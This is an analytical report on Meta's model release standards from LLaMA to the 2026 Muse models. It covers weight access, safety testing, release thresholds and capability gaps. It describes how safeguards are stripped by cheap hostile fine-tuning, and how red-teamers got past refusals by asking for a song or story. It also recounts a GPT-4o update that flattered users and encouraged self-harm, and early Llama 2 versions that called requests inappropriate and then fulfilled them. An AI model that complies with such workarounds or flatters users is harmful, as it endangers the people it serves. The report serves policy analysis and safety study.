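# Meta's release standards from LLaMA to Muse: did falling behind make it less careful?

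## What counts as a release standard, and what has Meta released?

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama family of large language models, in February 2023. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer what a user writes. Over the next three and a half years, Meta changed how it shared these models more than once. It gave LLaMA only to approved researchers, let the public download Llama 2, 3 and 4, kept its first Muse models on its own servers in 2026, and later that year published some Muse models while holding back its best. Over the same period, the gap between Meta and the leading laboratories shrank, grew and shrank again. Falling behind may have led Meta to cut corners to catch up, or to give its models away because it had less to lose. Testing these explanations requires a definition of care that covers more than whether people can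 download a model.

### Weights, licences and degrees of openness

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples until the model's outputs meet the objective its developers set. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that studied open models in 2024, pointed out that architecture and training data also affect a model's performance. But someone who has the weights and a little code can run the model on their own machine, without the training data or the developer's computers. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples, to teach it a neglected language or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning typically takes far less skill, money and computing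 power than building a model from scratch.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, sorts models into seven degrees of access. The first four are closed. In the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. In the second, people can use it only through an app or website. In the third, other software can send requests to the model on the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). In the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model through the API, but they never hold the weights. The fifth degree covers open-weight models, such as Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download, usually under a licence with conditions. The sixth and seventh add the training data and code, with restrictions on use in the sixth and none in the seventh.

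Only the far end of that scale is open source in the strict sense, and Meta's use of the term for Llama has caused a long dispute. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of activity. It repeated the complaint a year later for the Llama 3 series in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. The Llama 4 licence still requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Meta also withheld the code it used to train the Llama models.

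Whether people can download a model matters more for safety than its licence does. NTIA observed that licences with behavioural rules can be hard to enforce, and a contract will rarely deter someone who already plans a crime. The missing training data and code also matter more than the licence, because without them outsiders can examine the finished model but cannot check what went into it.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

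A developer can quickly withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published that year and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a model's page, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run it and share it. About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, someone put the weights on a file-sharing network, and takedown requests could not remove the copies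 people had saved. The developer of an open-weight model can also release a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch to it.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse, close accounts, and filter inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without sending the developer any data, and can leave out the filters.

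Refusals trained into the weights last a little longer. Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance independent testers have confirmed is around several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. They add that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. There are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

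This affects how to interpret a developer's safety results. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta credited the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, later safety training, and guardrails around the whole system. If Meta had published the weights, the guardrails would have stopped applying immediately, and users could have removed the safety training within hours. Filtering would have held up best, because removing safeguards can't reveal knowledge the model never learned, though a user could still supply that knowledge by giving the model a textbook.

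NTIA saw model size as the one remaining means of control, because very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands. That control is weakening. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), but it runs on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

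### The five parts of a release standard

A release standard is the set of rules and practices that determine whether a company releases a model, in what form, and what it discloses. It has five parts: who may get the weights, what the developer tests before release, what results would block it, what the developer publishes, and whether its claims about the released model are accurate. A company can loosen one part while tightening another.

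Access is the easiest to observe. It loosens when more people can get the weights, sooner and on fewer conditions, and tightens when the company limits them to vetted users or keeps them to itself. Staged release is in between, with the developer widening access step by step and watching for trouble before making the weights public. Meta loosened access with Llama 2. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it had offered the weights case by case for non-commercial research, citing the prevention of misuse as one reason. Five months later, *Llama 2* (2023) offered the new model's weights to anyone who accepted a licence and an acceptable use policy, and allowed commercial use.

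Testing is stricter when it covers more dangers, involves more outsiders, and uses a model closer to the one people will run, including people who mean harm. For open weights, that means also testing altered copies, so a company that runs identical tests on a closed and an open model is holding the open one to a looser standard. Casper and colleagues found no tests of altered copies in the technical reports of most leading open-weight models, and knew of only one family, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Outside testers help with both open and closed models, and Meta let one outside group, Apollo Research, examine a near-final version of Muse Spark.

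Tests restrain a company only if some result would stop the release. A threshold is tight if it is specific and the company writes it down before the results come in. It is loose if it is vague, too high for any foreseeable model to reach, or open to exceptions after the fact. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 version of its safety policy, has a section on such thresholds. The verdict also depends on how the model is released. Meta found Muse Spark within safe margins "given its deployment context", which was that the model ran on Meta's own servers, and the same model might fail if it were released as a download.

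A release threshold also depends on what a model is compared with. NTIA assessed open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing weights adds to that already posed by closed models, other technologies and previously published weights. Meta had urged this approach in its comment to the agency. Under this test, a company that falls behind can release more freely without changing its rule, because its rivals' stronger models already provide most of what its own could. A release that looks careless may therefore reflect the same threshold applied to a relatively weaker model. However, NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can accumulate over successive releases.

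Developers publish anything from a model card, which briefly describes a model's training, tests and limits, to a full report on its catastrophic-risk tests and the decision to release it. Meta adopted the fuller form with Muse Spark, as Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced. A publication standard is stricter when it covers methods and unwelcome results, and when the document comes out no later than the model. Late publication matters more with open weights, because the release can't be reversed if a reader then finds a flaw. On 15 October 2026 Meta put the weights of Muse Spark Open online with a model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon".

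The last part, accuracy, is whether the model a company describes is the one it released. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score on LMArena, a website that ranks models by people's votes, but the score came from a specially tuned version that Meta had not released. Smaller mismatches are easy to miss. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from the project behind a widely used toolkit for building models, treats Muse Spark Open as the published form of Muse Spark 1.2. But Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, so a safety result for one may not hold for the other. This standard is tighter when a developer names the exact version behind each claim and gives outsiders the means to repeat the measurement.

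### Why a closed model is not necessarily a careful one

Closing a model restricts access but doesn't change the rest of the release standard. It improves safety by keeping the weights from people who would strip out the safeguards and by letting the developer withdraw the model later. But a company can close a model it has barely tested, and its reason may be to charge for access rather than to prevent harm. Closed models can also still be misused, since users can get past refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and anyone who stole the weights would face none of the developer's safeguards.

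Closing a model also shuts out many of the people who would have checked the developer's work. Researchers who have the weights can study the model's internal workings, fine-tune it to find abilities that ordinary prompting misses, and repeat the developer's tests on a fixed copy. Through an API, they can mostly only ask the model questions, on the developer's terms. Casper and colleagues credit the open release of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier (the capability of the best publicly available models). By contrast, Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark at its launch as more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because only selected partners could reach it through an API. Meta relaxed this three months later, when de Paola, Treacy and Walters (2026), in *Build with Muse Spark, now available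 on Meta Model API*, announced a public preview for developers in the United States.

Outside inspection may miss important flaws, but without it the public has to rely mostly on the developer's own account and reports from testers the developer invited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that opening the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back open science or concentrate power. Which danger is greater depends on what the model can do. Publishing a weak model's weights adds little risk and allows some scrutiny, but the risk grows as models become more capable.

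### Meta's releases, 2023 to 2026

| Model | Date | Form of access |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | Weights for approved researchers, case by case |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Open-weight |
| Code Llama | 24 August 2023 | Open-weight |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | Open-weight |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | Open-weight |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | Open-weight |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | Open-weight |
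| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 5 April 2025 | Open-weight |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed: Meta's app and website, private API preview |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | Closed at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open-weight |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed: API and Meta's coding tool, Muse Code |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed: Muse Code subscribers only |
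| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open-weight |

The Muse versions followed one another quickly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* appeared three months after the original Muse Spark, and by October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) was comparing the company's new flagship with Muse Spark 1.3.

Muse Spark 1.2 is the one model in the table that went from closed to open. According to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026), it launched closed five days before the release of Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops. On the day of the Glimmer release, Meta said it planned to open the weights of 1.2 as well (Fortune, 2026), and it did so about ten weeks after the closed launch. Meta could have learned very little from five days of use when it announced this plan, although the sequence resembles a staged release, in which a period of supervised use comes before the download.

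## How far behind the leading models was Meta at each release?

Testing whether falling behind changed Meta's release standards requires knowing how far behind it was at each release. According to independent figures, Meta was far behind the leading models in 2023, almost level with them in July 2024, far behind again in 2025, and about half that far behind in April 2026. The same figures show that it lost its lead among open-weight developers at the end of 2024 and has not regained it with its later open releases.

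### Points and months

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. A single benchmark works poorly for comparing models over several years, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's overall capability to its expected score. The curves vary in steepness, and those for harder benchmarks sit higher on the scale. Epoch AI links the benchmarks using models tested on more than one of them, so it can place LLaMA and a 2026 model on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both.

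The scale's units are arbitrary, set by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI intends a ten-point difference to mean the same anywhere on the scale. The gap in points is the best rival's score minus Meta's.

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a second scale, its Intelligence Index, based on tests of office work, coding, science and factual knowledge. The index covers recent Meta models that are missing from Epoch AI's September data, but its scores can be compared only within the same version.

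The gap is easier to grasp as the time between the first release by another developer with at least the same score and Meta's own release. Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, scores 128.97 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The first rival model to reach that score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00), released on 20 June 2024, so Meta was 33 days behind. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was slightly below it at 128.80. Llama 4 Maverick, released on 5 April 2025, scores 133.03. OpenAI had passed that score on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview (135.77) and o1-mini (136.64), so Meta was 205 days behind, or nearly seven months.

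Tiny differences in score can change this measure a lot. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.16 in August 2026, just above the 155.07 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, so the first rival to match it was GPT-5.3 Codex, six months earlier. If Meta's model had scored a tenth of a point lower, the measured lag would have been nearly eight months.

A gap in points also represents fewer months when the top score is rising faster. Epoch AI finds that the top score rose by about 6 points a year until reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) A six-point gap equaled about a year of progress in early 2024 but only about five months in 2026.

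| Meta model | Release | Meta's score | Best rival's score | Gap in points | Gap in months | Whose scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 109.7 | 126.2 (GPT-4, 18 days later) | 16.5 | Unknown | Epoch AI |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 12.6 | At least 4 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1.0 | 1 | Epoch AI |
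| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11.6 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 6.0 | 4½ | Epoch AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | 61 (different scale) | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 5 | 3 | Artificial Analysis |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | None given | None given | Parity claimed | Parity claimed | Meta |

Two entries are incomplete because Epoch AI's data begin in 2023. The data include no rival older than LLaMA, and an earlier model may have reached Llama 2's level before GPT-4.

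These sources are also not fully independent of the developers. Epoch AI runs many tests itself and takes other results from outside leaderboards, but for older benchmarks it uses scores that developers reported for their own models. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, often with early access from Meta.

### Catching up by July 2024

In 2023 Meta was further behind than the months column suggests. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Meta did not match it until Llama 3.1 405B, sixteen months later. Even Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, scored 122.6 against GPT-4's 126.2. Llama 2 70B was 12.6 points behind the frontier, which was about two years of progress at the pace of the time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, calls it the first open model to approach the frontier, which is fair as a comparison with earlier open models.

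Meta announced Llama 3.1 405B as competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI's scores support this. Epoch's 90% range for the Meta model is 124.7 to 130.8, so a one-point deficit is too small to show that Meta trailed. Meta published the model's weights when it was as close to the frontier as it has been on any release date with an independent score, so its openness in 2024 can't be explained by having only weak models to give away.

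### Falling back in 2025

Maverick's 11.6-point deficit is well outside the margin of error, since its 90% range ends at 135.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's begins at 142.6.

Much of the difference came from reasoning models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek had all released some by then, but Maverick was not one. Maverick was only 4.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6 and was the best model that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning. Meta had improved on Llama 3.1 by four points in under nine months, which would have been respectable before reasoning models let its rivals improve faster.

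Meta's own evidence was more favorable, but part of it was an LMArena score for an unreleased version of Maverick. Meta had also previewed a larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but people could not download it.

Meta was furthest behind between releases, because it released no new flagship for a year after Maverick. Just before Muse Spark's launch in April 2026, Maverick was still Meta's highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's data. It was 25.5 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, and almost nineteen months had passed since OpenAI first reached Maverick's level. A company decides how to build and release a model well before launch, so the pressure on Meta while it prepared Muse Spark was probably closer to that of a nineteen-month gap than a four-month one.

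### Recovering in 2026

Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's new Superintelligence Labs division, raised the company's best score by nearly 20 points. Its gap to the frontier is uncertain. Epoch AI recalculates all its scores together as results arrive, so a model's score can change after its release. The September data put Meta 6 points and four and a half months behind. An earlier Epoch AI table, whose newest models date from May 2026, has Muse Spark at 155.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, a gap of 2.6 points and two months. Both versions put Meta much closer to the frontier than in 2025.

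The recovery wasn't steady. On the September data, Muse Spark 1.1 was 8.2 points behind in July and Muse Spark 1.2 was 7.3 behind in August, because the leading models' scores had risen faster than Meta's. Weiss (2026) reported in Fortune that Meta claimed Muse Spark 1.1 surpassed "prior products" from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That claim didn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same day and which scored almost seven points higher than Meta's model.

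The other index, from Artificial Analysis, shows a similar path. In April, its *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Constantin's *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026) put the leaders at 57. By July, Artificial Analysis had restated Muse Spark's score as 43, eight points below GPT-5.4. Its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave the successor 51, nine points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In August, the gap was seven points, 54 against 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

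Muse Spark 1.3 narrowed the gap again. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) scored the publicly available version at 61 on its index, against 66 for Claude Fable 5.1. A stronger setting, available only to Meta's partners, scored 62. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, also scored 62 on the same version of the index, so Meta was just under three months behind.

Most of the improvement came from agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to complete a job in many steps. On a test of banking customer service, the public version rose from 35% to 47%, and the partners' version reached 52%, the highest score of any model. On CritPt, a test of scientific reasoning, the public version rose from 18% to 26%. On a test of working with long documents, both versions fell from 83% to 79%. The five-point gap is an average across work where Meta was ahead and work where it was behind.

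Artificial Analysis now lists the partners' version at 37, but it has moved to a new version of its index, so the difference between 62 and 37 does not reflect a real decline. Meta's rivals were also catching up quickly, and being a few points from the top was becoming less unusual. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six developers had a model above 50, up from two in early June.

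### The parity claim for Muse Wonder

The claim that Muse Wonder matched the leading models comes from Meta itself. On 12 October 2026, Meta reported state-of-the-art results on key benchmarks for personal and professional agents, memory and coding. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, said the model matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. Constantin counted this as Meta's third frontier claim of the year and wrote that it came without published benchmarks. Meta's announcement included comparisons with other frontier models and linked to a fuller report, but Meta chose the tests and presented the results.

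Results of that kind still have some value. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the April model, the company gave each rival the higher of its own score and Meta's reproduction, and ran every model at its highest reasoning setting. This guards against understating competitors' performance but doesn't address the choice of benchmarks. A claim of parity on coding, finance and law also leaves out most of what a general index covers.

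Meta also acknowledged that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ in how well they handle unfamiliar work. It compared Muse Spark 1.3 with the larger Muse Wonder Full on tasks it had and had not targeted in training. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. If that holds elsewhere, Muse Wonder could be a bigger step than its headline scores suggest, and Muse Spark 1.3 may have been further behind the biggest rival models than the five-point gap suggests.

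Any parity Meta had with the leading models in October was short-lived. By 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index, and Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's separate coding index.

### Meta's place among open-weight developers

Meta's distance from closed models matters for its competitive position, but comparing a release with models people could already download is more useful for judging the risk it adds. Meta led the downloadable models for most of 2023 and 2024, then lost the lead. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores. Its last row uses Muse Spark 1.2 as a stand-in for Muse Spark Open, which had extra safety training.

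| Meta's open-weight model | ECI | Best open-weight model from another developer | ECI | Meta's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 113.6 | Falcon-40B | 103.9 | +9.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | 122.6 | Mixtral 8x22B | 121.2 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 129.0 | Qwen2-72B | 125.3 | +3.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 133.0 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | −6.7 |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | −2.2 |

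Before Llama 3.1, other developers had overtaken Meta only briefly. The Chinese company 01.AI and France's Mistral passed Llama 2 in late 2023, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen passed Llama 3 within two months of its release. Each time, Meta responded with a stronger model. After Llama 3.1, Meta lost its lead more lastingly. Qwen2.5-72B drew level in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 went four points ahead that December. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the computing power Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, then new Qwen models and Moonshot's Kimi K2. In August 2025 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also overtook Meta's Maverick, so Meta no longer led even among American developers.

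In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) listed the key open-weight models since 2023. The list begins with LLaMA and includes Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but no later Meta model.

For part of 2026, the best open-weight model was ahead of Meta's best closed model. Muse Spark had launched slightly above the strongest open-weight models, but the open-weight Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scored higher than both Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 on the two indexes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model five ECI points behind the best closed model on 1 September. Muse Spark 1.2, then still closed, was seven points behind that closed model.

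These comparisons may overstate the performance of open-weight models, including Meta's. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on. The seven-month figure for Maverick may be too low for the same reason.

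Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a mid-ranking model. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 35 on its index, level with Kimi K2.5 and behind Qwen3.6 27B, a model of similar size. The far larger Maverick scored 14 on the same version of the index. Muse Spark Open was much stronger, and Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. Seven weeks later, another company held that position. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

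Judged by marginal risk, Llama 3.1 405B was therefore a more consequential release than Llama 4 Maverick or Muse Spark Open. It was more capable than any model the public could download before its release in July 2024. When Meta released Maverick in April 2025 and Muse Spark Open in October 2026, people could already download a stronger open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

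## How did Meta decide what to release from LLaMA to Llama 3?

Between February 2023 and July 2024, Meta dropped most of its limits on who could get its models and began testing them much more thoroughly. It vetted everyone who applied for LLaMA but hardly tested whether the model could help a criminal. Seventeen months later it let almost anyone download Llama 3.1 405B, after studying whether the model would help people break into computers or plan chemical and biological attacks. Meta's testing became stricter while the company went from far behind the leading models to about a month behind.

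### LLaMA: vetting the users instead of testing the model

Meta released LLaMA under a noncommercial licence and decided case by case who could have access. Researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations could apply, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta wanted them to work on the model's known faults, which it listed as bias, toxic comments and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

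Meta's own safety tests covered little beyond those faults. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) had the models continue about 100,000 prompts and used an automated service to score the results for toxicity. The largest model, with 65 billion parameters, scored worse than the smaller ones. Asking it to finish the sentence politely and respectfully raised its average toxicity from 0.128 to 0.141, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a test of stereotypes, LLaMA did about as well as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. On a test of truthfulness, 57% of the largest model's answers were true. Touvron and colleagues wrote that such tests were not enough to understand the risks fully, and they reported no tests on fraud, hacking or weapons.

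The access rule lasted about a week before the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People then put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. One user ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single data-centre chip. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version, which Touvron and colleagues had found better than GPT-3 on most benchmarks, on a laptop. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* that by 8 March the leak had set off an argument about whether companies should share such models at all.

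A rule like Meta's works only if every recipient keeps the weights private. Suppose 500 people receive them and each has a 1% chance of leaking them. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Vetting can lower each person's chance of leaking, but it would have to lower it a great deal when hundreds of people hold the weights.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of a Senate subcommittee on technology law, made a similar point in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how little protected it, and accused the company of having "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. As evidence, they noted that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son and begging for money,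 while LLaMA wrote it. They also contrasted Meta's sparse account of its testing with the longer documents OpenAI had published for GPT-4, a closed model.

The senators saw some value in open models. They wrote that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in them, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could entrench those companies. To learn how Meta had made its decision, they asked nine questions, with answers due by 15 June. One was whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or on its own servers, which would have kept the weights under its control. Another was whether it had any policy on when a model should not be public. Meta published its first such policy in 2025.

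No written reply from Meta appears to be public. According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment to reporters and reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open research at a company meeting that week.

Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, defended the release. He told VentureBeat that LLaMA was less capable than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than models open groups had already published. He said Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model from a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates, was even better. He concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference to how widely language models spread.

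Test scores contradict part of this, because they show that the leak gave the public a markedly better model than the ones Manning named. When Meta later compared LLaMA with Falcon for the *Llama 2* paper, the largest LLaMA scored higher in all eight groups of benchmarks. Epoch AI's scores also put LLaMA ahead. GPT-NeoX-20B, Manning's example of an earlier open model, scored 34% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, while LLaMA scored 63%.

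But a better model was not necessarily a dangerous one. At a U.S. Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks, though he worried about those that would follow in two or three years. He said this even though Anthropic sells closed models, which gave him a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. Meta had released LLaMA with very little evidence about misuse, but the model was probably too weak for that to matter much.

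### Llama 2: a commercial licence and a larger test

When its access rule failed, Meta responded by dropping it. About a week after the senators' letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a commercial version. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the letter.

Anyone who accepted the licence could now use the model commercially. The use policy banned uses that broke laws or regulations. Llama's 700-million-user condition, which affects only a handful of very large competitors, protects Meta's commercial position but does nothing to stop fraudsters.

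Meta also left part of the safety work to the people who downloaded the model. It published a guide to responsible use and sample code for filtering the model's inputs and outputs. It told developers to run their own safety tests before launching an application, because Meta's own tests had been in English and could not cover every situation.

Even so, Meta did far more testing than it had for LLaMA. More than 350 people took part in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully before its release. They included employees, contractors and people from outside firms, some of them experts in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They worked in small teams, each focused on one kind of harm or one method of attack. They found that early versions often described a request as inappropriate and then fulfilled it anyway, and that testers could reliably get around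 a refusal by asking for a song or a story. Meta used the successful attacks as training data for the next version.

To track progress, Meta counted how many prompts a tester could find per hour that made the model break its rules. For the smallest model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so a tester who had needed about half an hour to find one now needed more than two hours. On average, each new version also resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked on earlier ones. This was a real improvement, but two hours is not long for someone with a serious criminal purpose, and people can share a prompt that works.

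Meta then compared its chat models with others on nearly 2,000 hostile prompts. Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and the majority decided whether it broke the rules. Llama 2-Chat broke the rules about as often as, or less often than, ChatGPT and the open chat models tested. Meta warned that it had judged all the models by its own content standards, which probably favored its own models.

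These results apply only to Llama 2-Chat, the version trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. Meta also released the base models it had built the chat versions from. On one benchmark, 24.6% of the largest base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Someone who wanted a model without safety training could download one from Meta rather than remove the training from a chat version. Meta advised users of the base models to be "particularly cautious".

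The same problem weakens Meta's brief statement on weapons. Meta tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It reported that the findings were marginal and that it had mitigated them, but gave no method or numbers. If the mitigation was training the chat model to refuse, it did not apply to the base models.

A week after Llama 2 came out, Blumenthal told the July hearing that Meta had released the first LLaMA without much consideration of risk. He said Llama 2 came with more documentation of safety work, but that business decisions seemed to be driving Meta's agenda. Both of his points about Llama 2 fit the evidence. Meta tested it more carefully than the first model and published much more about the tests, but in the same release it gave up control over who could use the model.

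### The models Meta held back

Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes and released three. It held back the 34-billion-parameter base and chat models. In a footnote to the paper, Meta described this as a delay due to "a lack of time to sufficiently red team" and gave no new date. This is a rare documented case of a developer holding back a finished model because safety testing was incomplete.

The decision meant holding back a 34-billion-parameter model that had taken about 1.04 million hours of chip time to train, almost a third of the total for the whole family. Meta had also finished the model's chat version and included it in the paper's comparisons.

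No published result clearly shows a problem with the 34-billion-parameter version. It gave the highest share of truthful and informative answers of the four chat models, 67%, and produced almost no toxic text. But in human ratings it appeared to break the rules about as often as Falcon, which Meta ranked behind the Llama 2-Chat family as a whole, so it may have done worse than the other sizes. Meta did not connect this result with the delay, and said it held the model back because testing was unfinished.

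Meta held back the fourth Llama 2 model because its red-teaming was incomplete, though few people would have known this if it had released the model with the other three. In Meta's own comparison, Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4, scoring 69% against 86% on MMLU and 30% against 67% on a coding test. The decision is some evidence against the idea that a company that is far behind will be less careful in order to catch up.

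Still, Meta gave up little by waiting. The 70-billion-parameter model, which it did publish, beat the delayed one in all eight groups of benchmarks. Meta couldn't offer a convenient middle size to users with less computing power, but it still released its best model, and the delay kept no new ability from the public. The lack of time also implies a deadline, which Meta met for the family as a whole. The episode shows that Meta had a procedural rule and followed it when it had fairly little to lose.

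### Testing whether Llama 3 would help an attacker

The decision to release Llama 3.1 405B a year later mattered more, because it was close to the best closed models and stronger than anything the public could already download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two studies Meta ran to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people can do without it.

| | Cyberattack study | Chemical and biological study |
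|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 volunteers from within Meta: 31 experts and 31 novices | Teams of two, with either no training or some; number of teams not given |
| Task | Two simulated hacking challenges | A plan for a fictitious attack, written in six hours |
| Comparison | The same people, first without the model and then with it | Different teams, some with the model and some without |
| Without the model | Open internet | Internet |
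| With the model | Open internet and Llama 3 405B | Internet and Llama 3, with added tools |
| Measure | Phases of the attack completed | Experts' scores for the plan |
| Reported result | "Insignificant uplift" for both groups | "No significant uplift", overall or in subgroups |

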